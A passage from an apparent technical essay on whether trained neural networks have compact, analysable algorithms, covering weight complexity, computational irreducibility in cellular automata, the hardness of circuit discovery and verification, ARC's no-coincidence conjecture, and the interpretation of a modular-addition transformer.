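These experiments provide something that is otherwise very hard to get, which is good evidence that particular weights have no very short description. Suppose someone could compress a network that held 2 bits of random facts per weight down to 1 bit per weight. The compressed network would then give a description of the facts that was shorter than the facts themselves, and the counting argument makes this extremely unlikely for random data. (Strictly speaking, the generator and seed behind the random facts are a short description, but nobody could work out the seed from the weights.)

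Ordinary language models don't learn from random data, so for them the capacity is only an upper limit on how much arbitrary detail they can hold. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Given still more text, they memorised less about particular passages and learned more about general patterns. The capacity figures don't measure how much of a finished model is facts and how much is general patterns.

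### Complexity during training

Some researchers have tried to estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of weights directly and to watch it change during training. Their method relies on a table that other researchers made by running trillions of very small programs and counting how often each pattern of zeros and ones came out. Patterns that come out often probably have short programs, so they get low values in the table. The table only covers tiny patterns, so to score a large matrix of zeros and ones, one cuts it into blocks of 4 × 4. The score is

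sum over all different blocks of (table value of the block + log₂ of the number of times it occurs).

In *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) estimated the algorithmic complexity of networks whose weights can take only two values. They trained five sizes of network on shrunken images of handwritten digits, with 200 runs for each size. The estimated complexity fell as the networks' errors fell. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.72 to 0.81 for the smallest networks, which reached 52% accuracy, and was 0.91 for the largest, which reached 89%. They rescaled all the measurements before comparing them, so the correlations don't show how far complexity fell.

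They also ran a control in which both the images and the labels were random, so a network could only memorise. The correlation was still 0.72 to 0.77, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for networks of the same size on real digits. So a falling score alone is not good evidence that a network has found a simple rule.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues extended the method to ordinary networks. They rounded each weight to an 8-bit number and scored the first bits of all the weights together, then the second bits, and so on. When they trained four networks with 0.57 to 13.7 million weights on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the score of the largest fell to about 5% of its starting value. (Their tables list 90% to 97% for the four networks, which fits if these numbers are the size of the fall.) In one experiment, the score rose again when a network began to overfit, memorising its examples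 at the expense of performance on new ones. In another, a network learned arithmetic with remainders, and its score fell only when it began to get unseen examples right. In four Pythia language models with 70 million to a billion weights, the score of the first bits stayed nearly flat for much of training and fell after the models' errors had levelled off.

The fall to 5% is weaker evidence against step 2 than it sounds, because a score of 5% doesn't mean that the weights could be stored in 5% of the space. The largest clothes network has a layer of 2,048 × 4,096 weights, so its first bits form 524,288 blocks of 16 bits. Only 2^16 = 65,536 different blocks are possible, so if the bits were random, each block would occur about eight times. The score counts each different block once and adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits for its repeats. It leaves out which block goes where, which is needed to rebuild the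 layer's first bits and takes 16 bits per position, or 8.4 million bits in total.

The results for other networks are less dramatic and depend on details of the method. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues scored 100 trained image models with up to 100 million weights and compared them with untrained versions. For the first bits, the median score was 89% of the untrained value when the researchers cut off the most extreme weights, 78% when they cut off fewer, and 35% when they cut off none. The last few bits looked random in all the models. The method can't detect patterns that only show up across more than a few neighbouring weights. A compact algorithm spread over a whole network could easily be such a pattern, so even a high score would not rule one out.

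### Facts and procedures

A table of the world's capital cities is hard to compress, because knowing the capital of France doesn't help much with the capital of Peru. But the table is easy to understand, and anyone can look up or correct an entry without a theory of how countries choose their capitals. Long multiplication compresses well, because a few rules solve an unlimited number of problems. If a language model consists of an enormous table and a fairly small set of procedures, people could understand every part of it even though the whole could have no compact algorithm.

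*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) argues that these two kinds of content respond differently to progress in AI. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year an obscure institution was founded. A model that can narrow the year to a range of 500 years still needs about 9 bits to store the right one. Among 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the number of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the size. Among models of the same size, the share of correct answers rose by only 0.13 percentage points with each month of release date, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li calculates that it should have risen by 1.29 points a month if models were learning to pack facts as efficiently as they pack other abilities.

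For those other abilities, Li relies on a published trend, the "Densing Law", in which capability per weight doubles about every three and a half months. Li's example is that a model with 7 billion weights in 2026 matches one with 70 billion in 2023 on general tests. This example is hard to reconcile with the trend, because doubling at that rate would give a tenfold saving in one year and more than a thousandfold saving in three. Even so, a tenfold saving in three years would contrast clearly with the lack of any measurable saving for facts.

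The study has some weaknesses. It is a preprint by a single author at a company. Li also dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which makes the link between size and knowledge look tidier than it is. Developers may also have put more effort into reasoning and coding than into obscure facts, in which case the flat trend would partly reflect their priorities.

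A system can learn more facts by training on more text or looking things up, without analysing its weights. To become better at designing AI systems, it would mainly need better ways of reasoning, planning and learning. A commenter on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* suggested that the part of a mind that decides what to do is probably very simple compared with its model of the world. If so, step 2 could be true of the whole network even though the part that most needs improving has a compact algorithm, and step 3 would not follow.

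Go is the best reason to doubt that a network's procedures would be compact if they were separated from its facts. A Go program needs to know almost nothing about the world, yet nobody has found a compact way to judge a position. Choosing a promising experiment might take a few general rules that cover every case, as multiplication does, or thousands of small patterns that each help a little, as judging a Go position does. The trend towards smaller models gives some support to the first possibility, but those models are still large. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights would fill 7 million pages, and nobody knows how many of those pages its procedures would need.

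## Processes that cannot be predicted without running them

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running it step by step. Even a procedure that fits on one line can be irreducible. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, worked out the idea in the 1980s while studying cellular automata, the rows of on-or-off cells that Finzi and colleagues used to test epiplexity. Irreducibility is another way to reach step 3 of the argument, because someone might have a short, complete description of a system and still have to try changes to find out which ones improve it.

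### Rule 30

In the simplest automata, a rule is a list of eight results, one for each combination of a cell and its two neighbours. Wolfram numbers the rules by reading the eight results as a binary number. In binary, 30 is 00011110, so rule 30 is:

| Left, middle, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state of middle cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

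Starting with a single cell on, the first four steps are:

| Step | Cells | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 1 |
| 1 | 000111000 | 1 |
| 2 | 001100100 | 0 |
| 3 | 011011110 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |

At step 2, for example, the middle cell turns off because it and both its neighbours were on at step 1, and 111 gives 0. Nobody knows a formula for the middle cell's state at later steps. The obvious way to find its state after a million steps is to work out every cell that could affect it, which takes about half a trillion applications of the rule.

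Nobody has proved that rule 30 is irreducible. Wolfram ran many automata and hypothesised that most of those with complex or random-looking behaviour are irreducible. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld noted in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that, of the 256 rules in the same family as rule 30, only rule 110 had a known proof of irreducibility.

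Irreducibility is different from having no short description:

| | Quick answer | No known shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | Rule 128: a cell stays on only if it and both its neighbours are on | Rule 30 |
| Long description | A table of a billion coin tosses | A billion cells, each with its own randomly chosen rule |

Under rule 128, a solid block of cells loses one cell at each end at every step, so we can tell without running the automaton that a block of 100 disappears after 50 steps. Looking up one entry in the table of coin tosses is just as quick, however long the table is.

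Running a trained network takes a fraction of a second, so it is easy to find its output for any single input. But nobody can run a network on every possible input, and it may be impossible to know how a modified network would behave without testing it.

Still, the effect of a change can be predictable even when the outcome is not. In the table for rule 30, switching the left-hand cell always switches the result, so 011 gives 1 and 111 gives 0. Suppose someone runs the automaton for a million steps, finds the middle cell off and wants it on. They can switch the starting cell a million places to the left. The effect moves one place to the right at each step and reaches the middle cell at step one million, and no other effect of the change can get there in time. This is an analytic improvement to a process that is probably irreducible, and it needs no second trial. Most other changes to the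 starting row have no such guarantee. Step 3 therefore requires both that the process is irreducible and that nobody can foresee the effects of useful changes.

### Wolfram's minimal models

In August 2024, Wolfram argued in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that neural networks depend on irreducible computation. He wanted learning systems simple enough to draw in full, so he began with an ordinary network of about 100 adjustable numbers, trained to compute a simple function with a few jumps. He then limited each unit to inputs from at most two others and found that the network could still learn the function.

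Next, he replaced the weights with what he calls a rule array, a grid in which each row is one time step of an automaton and each position uses one of two rules. In one version, every cell combines two cells from the row above, using either AND (on if both are on) or XOR (on if exactly one is on). Choosing between AND and XOR at each position replaces setting a weight.

Wolfram trained these arrays by changing one randomly chosen position at a time and keeping the change unless it made the result worse. In one task, the pattern that grew from a single cell had to survive for exactly 30 steps. He tried 1,705 changes, 780 of which contributed to the final array. For the function with jumps, he represented numbers by the position of a single cell and made 50,000 changes. Different random sequences of changes produced different arrays, almost all of which computed the function accurately. He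 drew their activity but could not identify a mechanism in any of them.

Wolfram concluded that training finds complicated computations that "happen to work" instead of building structured mechanisms. This is like building a wall by fitting together whatever stones are lying around. Anyone can trace every step of such a computation, but he does not expect a general explanation in human terms of why it gives the right answer. He also thinks that requiring learned systems to be understandable would keep them from using irreducible computation and probably prevent the successes of modern machine learning.

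The experiments show that very simple systems can learn by blind trial and error, and that what they learn often looks disordered. They do not show that the tasks lack compact algorithms. Wolfram chose the tasks, and each had a short description before training started. He even built readable solutions to some of them. The table for rule 30 is equivalent to the formula

left XOR middle XOR right XOR (middle AND right).

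Wolfram used ordinary engineering to turn this formula into a rule array. The result is considerably larger than the arrays found by random changes, but a person with the formula can follow how it works. An array can therefore be opaque even when the function it computes has a compact algorithm. A self-improving system that knew the algorithm could replace the opaque array with a larger, readable one, but nobody has such a formula for image recognition.

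Some of the disorder probably comes from the training method. Wolfram kept changes that made no difference, and his maps of the arrays include regions where switching a position doesn't affect the result. In another experiment, he tested every possible change at each step and made the most helpful one. Starting from a uniform array, this method solved a survival task in a way he describes as very "mechanical", but it quickly got stuck on the function with jumps.

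Wolfram extrapolates to large networks, having trained nothing close to the size of a language model. He expects the computations in his arrays to be irreducible but does not prove it. His general principle is that systems with different details are usually equivalent in the computations they can do. Even if that is right, a system that can carry out an irreducible computation may not be using one for a given task. Wolfram expects that training will typically fail when a task requires getting every step of a particular irreducible computation right, which agrees with what Finzi and colleagues found for rule 30.

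Wolfram also acknowledges that every irreducible system contains "pockets" where shortcuts exist, which he calls an important loophole. In Rule 30, for example, the cells t places to the left and right of the starting cell are always on at step t, even when t is a million, because 001 and 100 both give 1. Wolfram leaves open whether the pockets in trained networks cover anything people want to know.

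### Loosemore on designing minds

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, used the study of complex systems to criticise AI design. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, a 2005 mailing-list message to Yudkowsky, he acknowledged that there had been much confusion about what he meant. He made the argument at greater length in a 2007 chapter, *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*.

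Loosemore defined a complex system as one whose overall behaviour is virtually impossible to derive from the rules its parts follow. He argued that intelligent systems must involve some complexity of this kind. If so, researchers should not expect to deduce how intelligent a system will be from a description of its mechanisms. Loosemore did not think anyone could prove that minds are complex in this sense.

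If Loosemore was right, Yudkowsky's seed AI could not reach its highest stage, where it connects a theory of intelligence to its own code. Loosemore wanted researchers to systematically test how each candidate mechanism affects the performance of the whole system, an approach he called "theoretical psychology".

This supports step 3 but not step 4. Loosemore thought that experimentation might free AI from a trap that had held it back for much of its history, so he evidently did not think that giving up analytic design would make progress slow. His support for step 3 is also limited, because a mind that involves some complexity may still have properties that one can derive from its parts, just as one can derive the effect of switching a distant cell from the table for rule 30.

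### Predicting less than everything

Wolfram suggested that irreducible processes in nature make complex systems so hard to model. Israeli and Goldenfeld replied that physicists rarely want to predict every detail. They looked for coarse-grained versions of automata, which leave out small details but predict the rest exactly.

Their method groups the cells into blocks of N and translates each block into a single coarse cell. This works only if running the original automaton for N steps and then translating the result gives the same row as translating the starting row and then running a coarse automaton for one step. The two results must match for every possible starting row.

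One of their examples is rule 146, which produces random-looking patterns. Under this rule, a cell is on at the next step only if the cell and its two neighbours are now 111, 100 or 001. The coarse version groups cells into blocks of three and turns a coarse cell on only if all three cells in its block are on. For example, if nine cells start as 111 111 110, the middle block is 110 after three steps of rule 146, so its coarse cell is off. Converting the starting blocks to coarse cells instead gives 1, 1, 0. One step of rule 128, which turns a cell on only after 111, then also turns the middle coarse cell off. The two calculations agree in every other case too, so rule 128 is a coarse version of rule 146.

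Rule 128 has a shortcut that makes some of rule 146's behaviour predictable. If the only solid blocks in the starting row are 100 adjacent ones (300 cells), they become 100 coarse cells, which disappear after 50 coarse steps. So no block will be solid after 150 steps of rule 146. The shortcut doesn't predict the pattern in the rest of the row.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules, but some are of little use. Their coarse version of rule 110, the rule with a proof of irreducibility, predicts correctly but leaves out everything that makes the rule interesting. It relies on the fact that rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010. If a coarse cell is on only for that sequence, all the coarse cells turn off after one coarse step and stay off.

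Rule 30 was one of the 16 rules for which they found no coarse version, and they suspected this was because of limited computing power. The number of non-trivial ways to translate blocks into on-or-off cells grows from 65,534 for blocks of four cells to about 3.4 × 10^38 for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, avoided checking most of these by abandoning a translation as soon as part of it led to a contradiction. They searched for cases where one of the 256 rules is a coarse version of another, using blocks of up to seven cells, and found 56 new ones. All 56 used blocks of five or six cells. There is still no known way to prove that a search has found every case.

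In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld explained why they had succeeded so often. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the 256 rules have a coarse version with on-or-off cells. A block of two has four possible states, but among automata with four-state cells and randomly chosen rules, only about one in 16 million has such a version. Coarse versions are more common for blocks because their rules are highly structured. Listing the results for every combination of three neighbouring four-cell blocks takes 16,384 bits, but an eight-bit rule determines them all. From further experiments, they concluded that almost every automaton probably has a coarse version at a large enough scale, though they could not prove it.

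This explanation makes the result less encouraging for trained networks. An automaton applies one short rule everywhere, while each connection in a network has its own weight. Lillicrap and Kording made a similar point about brains, contrasting nerve cells with the identical atoms of a gas. A network may still have a useful coarse description, but the success with automata is not strong evidence that it does.

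### Training as a complex system

Training resembles an automaton more closely, because gradient descent applies the same short formula to every weight at every step, although the data keep changing. In June 2026, Stein and Raidl argued in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that training is a complex system in the same sense as many natural systems. They discuss only the failure to understand how a network's weights change during training, which they distinguish from the failure to understand its predictions.

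They identify three sources of difficulty. The first is sensitivity to how training starts. They cite a network that learned when its initial weights came from one bell-shaped distribution but failed to settle when they came from another that differed in a single parameter. The second is feedback, since each weight's update depends on all the other weights and affects their next updates. The third is sensitivity to the training data and their order. In one experiment they cite, an invisible change to a single training image reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

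Weather forecasters face similar problems, but they also work with imperfect measurements and an imperfect model of the atmosphere. Researchers who train a network have the exact starting weights, data and update formula. Even so, according to Stein and Raidl, they often cannot foresee even the general character of a training run before they carry it out.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity "may be irreducible" because these properties are fundamental to how networks learn. They mean that nobody could remove it without fundamentally changing the learning process, which differs from Wolfram's claim that a computation has no shortcut. Their paper is a conceptual analysis of other people's experiments and doesn't measure how much opacity would remain after more research. One of their examples shows that research can reduce it. Some initial weights put many units in a range where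 their output hardly responds to their input, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights feeding those units very slowly. This explains why certain starting choices fail, and engineers can use the explanation to avoid them.

Stein and Raidl suggest that finding the right level of coarse-graining might be a promising way to analyse and simplify machine learning systems. The similarity between AlphaZero's two training runs is some evidence that training has stable large-scale features.

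Scaling laws are a simpler example. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from a few large-scale quantities. The formula used earlier to estimate the information in 125 billion tokens is one:

loss = 1.69 + A / N^α + B / D^β.

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants chosen to fit the results. Since α is about one third, a model needs about eight times as many weights to halve the second term. The formula leaves out the starting weights, the order of the data and every individual update. Unlike Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse automata, it was fitted to observations, so it is only approximate.

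A scaling law does not explain how a model works. Two models with the same N and D have the same predicted loss even if they have learned different algorithms, and the formula does not help anyone find the weights responsible for a mistake. Wolfram accepts that large learning systems routinely show such smooth regularities, but he doubts that these regularities will reveal anything about how the systems process information.

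Scaling laws can still help someone improve a system. An engineer who has fitted one to small training runs can estimate how much a larger run will reduce the loss before paying for it. This requires no understanding of the weights and takes far fewer resources than trying every option at full size. Step 4's assumption that improvement without analysis must be slow leaves out such estimates. They work only within narrow limits, however. An engineer can use the formula above to compare different amounts of data or numbers of weights, but would have to train several networks with a new architecture before knowing whether the same constants apply.

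## The computational cost of finding an explanation

Even if a trained network implements a compact algorithm, finding it may take too long. Computer scientists study how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size, and some have applied their methods to the search for explanations.

### Easy to check, hard to find

Suppose someone wants to find a small group of units that can produce a network's output on their own. Testing one group takes a single run of the network, but a network with 100 units has 2^100 possible groups, or about 10^30. At a billion tests per second, testing them all would take about 40 trillion years.

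Problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check form a class called NP. "Quick" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, or SAT, which is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets a list of conditions such as "a is true or b is false". Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

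If P ≠ NP, no method can be both quick and correct for every case of an NP-hard problem, though many individual cases may still be easy.

### Searching for circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one identifiable piece of its computation. It analyses multilayer perceptrons, networks made of plain layers of units. Language models also contain such layers.

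Given a network, one input and a number u, their basic problem is to find a circuit of at most u units that gives the same output for that input when the other units are removed. This problem is local because the circuit has to work only for the given input. In the global version, the circuit has to match the network on every possible input.

In the network that removed minus signs, the first unit outputs zero for an input of −2, so the second unit is enough. For an input of 3, the first unit is enough. A circuit that works for all inputs needs both.

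The local problem is NP-complete. The global problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which probably makes it harder, because even checking a proposed circuit may require comparing it with the network on a huge number of inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why researchers sometimes find a circuit that matches a network on their test inputs but not on others.

| Task | For given inputs | For every possible input |
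|---|---|---|
| Find at most u units that give the same output by themselves | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most u units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k units that, when set to their activity on one input, make the network treat other inputs the same way | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find units that respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another | Quick | Unknown |
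| Find a circuit that gives the same output, and one unit it can't do without | Quick | Unknown |

Some NP-hard problems take an explosive amount of time only when one particular quantity is large. Adolfi and colleagues looked for such quantities and found that most of the circuit-search problems they studied stay hard even when the network has few layers or the circuit has few units. For example, a search for a five-unit circuit in a network of a million units has about 8 × 10^27 possible groups to consider. Under standard assumptions, no method can avoid this kind of growth for every network.

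Approximating the smallest circuit is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out quick methods that always come within a fixed number of units of the smallest size, and quick methods that can come within any percentage of it the user chooses, taking longer for smaller percentages. They also ruled out three kinds of quick method that may occasionally fail, for example by giving a wrong answer for a small number of networks. The percentage result does not by itself rule out a quick method that always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

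The last task in the table is quick because it requires much less. One can remove units one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit gives the right output and needs the restored unit, but its other units may be unnecessary. An automated method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 similarly removes components one at a time if the effect on behaviour is small. Adolfi and colleagues think such methods produce interesting results because they suit this easier task. They think this also explains why the resulting circuits often contain unnecessary units or fail on new inputs.

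These results don't directly measure how much computation it takes to find a compact algorithm. Finding a circuit shows which units matter, but someone still has to work out what they compute. A person may also recognise an algorithm without finding the smallest circuit that carries it out.

### Checking what a network does

An engineer who thinks they understand a network can try to prove that it has some property. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this can be hard too. For networks whose units turn negative sums into zero, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input meets a list of conditions such as "the first input is between 0 and 1 and the output is above 5".

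The problem is hard because these networks can represent SAT problems. Let each true-or-false variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning true. "Not a" is then 1 − a, and "a or b" is

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b),

which is 0 if both inputs are 0, and 1 if either is 1. A single unit can compute the part with the maximum. An input of 0.5 would be neither true nor false, so the network also needs two units that compute the size of a − ½, ignoring its sign, much as the example network removed minus signs. Requiring the result to be ½ forces a to be exactly 0 or 1. An input that meets every requirement is a solution to the SAT problem, so a quick way to find such inputs would solve SAT quickly.

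Katz and colleagues tested their program on 300-unit networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Later verifiers can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, but mostly for narrow properties, such as whether any tiny change to a particular photograph would alter its label. The properties that matter for self-improvement, such as being better at choosing experiments, are often much harder to write as conditions on inputs and outputs.

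Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof depends on programs that may run forever, whereas a fixed, finite network always finishes. If the network's inputs are stored at fixed precision, there are only finitely many of them, and in principle someone could test them all. But there are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades, so exhaustive testing is infeasible even for a classifier of images this small. The obstacle for such a network is the amount of computation required, which Rice's theorem does not address. The theorem could apply to a system that runs a network in a loop with unlimited memory.

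### How short an explanation can be

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) studies how accurate a short explanation can be, regardless of how long it takes to find. It treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the network, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity.

The central theorem is that an explanation noticeably shorter than the shortest description of the network's function must differ from the network on at least one input. This follows from the definitions, because if the explanation and the network agreed on every input, the explanation would be a shorter description of that function. The theorem does not limit how rare the differences are, so an explanation of the image classifier could be wrong about only one picture in 10^1888. Rao uses the theorem to argue that no regulator can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can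 understand, and negligible error, but an error that rare would be negligible for most purposes.

Rao's result about random functions goes further, but it is too strong as stated. Rao claims that if coin tosses determine a function's yes-or-no answers, any explanation slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of inputs. With a table of 1,000 answers, however, someone could store 600, guess "no" for the rest, and get only about 200 wrong. Rao's proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the length of a large table, so very short explanations of random functions are inaccurate. But this is another version of the counting argument, and training doesn't choose functions at random.

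Rao also considers smooth functions, whose output can change only a little when their inputs change a little. One way to approximate such a function is to divide the space of possible inputs into small cubes and store one output for each. With ten divisions per input, two inputs give 100 cubes and ten inputs give 10 billion. Rao concludes that explanations must grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but the cubes give only an upper limit on the length needed. A function that always outputs 7 is smooth and has a one-line description however many inputs it has. Rao also offers a lower limit, but even if it held for every smooth function, it would only require the length to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Some smooth functions do need an exponentially long description, because their output can rise or dip separately in each cube, but Rao's argument doesn't show that trained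 networks compute such functions.

An explanation can be shorter if it only has to cover real data, which fill very little of the space of possible inputs. Hardly any random arrangement of pixels, for example, looks like a photograph. If inputs described by 1,000 numbers vary in only ten independent ways, the number of cubes needed grows with the tenth power of the precision instead of the thousandth. An explanation can be shorter still if it only has to cover inputs very close to a given one, where a single stored output may be accurate enough.

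### Hard problems that people solve anyway

The writer Ramez Naam also used complexity theory to argue against rapid self-improvement, but his argument does not depend on explanations. He argued that more intelligent minds are probably disproportionately harder to design. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, because 1.4² is about 2. The new AI would be only about 70% as intelligent as its designer.

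The pseudonymous writer Gwern responded to Naam and others in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Hardness proofs usually concern methods guaranteed to find the best answer even in the worst case, and people often don't need that guarantee. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, yet researchers have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. SAT solvers also work on some planning problems with millions of variables.

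Complexity classes also leave out constant factors, so better code or specialised chips can make a program many times faster without changing its class. Gwern adds that an AI can use more computers, and that a small advantage in solving problems may have large consequences. Naam's calculation assumes a fixed amount of computing power and a particular relation between difficulty and intelligence, neither of which follows from complexity theory.

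Some points in Gwern's essay about what AI systems could achieve also apply to finding explanations. Since the local circuit problem is NP-complete, researchers can translate it into SAT and try existing solvers. They can also change the problem by training networks that are easier to analyse. Accepting approximate answers helps less, because Adolfi and colleagues ruled out several kinds of approximation, though only for methods that have to work on nearly all possible networks. A method could fail on a vast number of networks that nobody would train and still succeed on the ones engineers use.

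Whether trained networks are easy cases is an empirical question. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because current methods often give conflicting results and find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. Those failures would also be likely if the structure existed and the methods were still poor at finding it.

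Analytic improvement may not need a complete explanation. An engineer who wants to repair one kind of mistake could use a circuit that includes some unnecessary units, make a change and test the result. But a circuit found using a few inputs may not show what the same units do on other inputs, so the repair could cause new mistakes there.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

A search for an explanation will also fail if none exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, bets that one always does. Its researchers start from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, rather than the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for the reason even if they had no proof. A trained network is also a mathematical object, and it predicts text far better than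 a random network does, so by the same principle there should be a reason for its performance.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this hope precise. It concerns reversible logic circuits (not circuits in the neural network sense), which are fixed arrangements of simple operations on bits. A circuit is reversible if its input can always be recovered from its output. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

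With n = 10, 2^20 inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a one in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of none is about e^(−1024), or 10^(−445). Yet a logic circuit that flips every bit produces none, for the obvious reason that it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

The conjecture is that a quick checking program exists which takes a logic circuit and a reasonably short piece of advice, and has two features:

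- For every logic circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random logic circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as a reason, though it need not be a proof. If 99% were replaced by 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every SAT problem with no solution has a short, easily checked proof that it has none. Most computer scientists doubt this, so the conjecture has to allow for the 1% of exceptions.

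Even if the conjecture is true, finding the advice could take too long, because the conjecture requires only that the advice exists and is quick to check. ARC also doesn't expect people to understand it. This would matter less for self-improvement than for human oversight, since a system could use a reason that no person can follow. A larger gap is that the conjecture is about logic circuits, so a proof would support the general principle but would not establish that the behaviour of every trained network has a reason of this kind. Someone who shares Wolfram's view of computational irreducibility could reply that some facts have no reason shorter than the computation itself.

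ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, and as of 2026 nobody appears to have proved or refuted it. Eric Neyman, who works at ARC, reported that in experiments with small logic circuits, the reason for the property was obvious on inspection, though this is weak evidence about large circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proved that very wide neural networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs if the function their units apply is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. They propose such networks as another setting for the conjecture, because independent outputs make it possible to say what would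 count as a coincidence.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) now spend much of their time on a related idea, the matching sampling principle. An engineer can estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs. According to the principle, a method that works from the weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones, should be able to do at least as well. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a method that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, but its accuracy is averaged over networks with random weights. A trained network may have structure that makes the estimate wrong, and the method would then need information about that structure.

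The same account includes a guess that such advice for AlphaZero might be a series of programs, starting with the short, slow training program and continuing with longer programs that run faster. Cryptography gives strong reason to think that structure can be hidden even from someone who has the full program, so ARC plans to record structure as training creates it instead of searching for it in the finished weights. Its researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and the account describes continued failure to find one as "a huge red flag".

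## Small networks that have been turned into algorithms

Researchers have recovered the algorithms of some small networks, although no method works for every network. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify a trained network's algorithm from its weights and internal activity. The best-known success involves a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. For 50 and 80, the answer is 130 − 113 = 17.

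### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. They turn each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, combine the embeddings in an attention layer, and pass the result through a layer of ordinary units. This one had embeddings of 128 numbers and a layer of 512 units, which makes about 227,000 weights. It gives each of the 113 possible answers a score and outputs the answer with the highest score.

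The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it fairly suddenly began to get the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

By then the network was adding angles. A clock takes remainders automatically, since three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The network arranges the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle in a similar way, but it uses five circles. On the first, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a full turn. On the others, a step covers 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113. The embedding gives a number's position on each circle as the cosine and sine of its angle. On the first circle, leaving out full turns, the two inputs are here:

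| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.1° | 0.341 | 0.940 |
| 80 | 328.1° | 0.849 | −0.528 |

The network has to find the position of the sum from these cosines and sines. A standard identity makes this possible:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.786.

A similar identity gives a sine of 0.619. These values belong to an angle of 38.2°, which is where 17 lies on this circle.

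To score a possible answer with angle z, the network uses a third identity:

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z.

The result is 1 if the answer is at the same angle as the sum, and lower otherwise. One circle is not enough, because 25 is only 3.2° away from 17 on the first circle and scores almost as well. The network therefore adds up the scores from all five. If every circle counts equally, the totals for three possible answers are:

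| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
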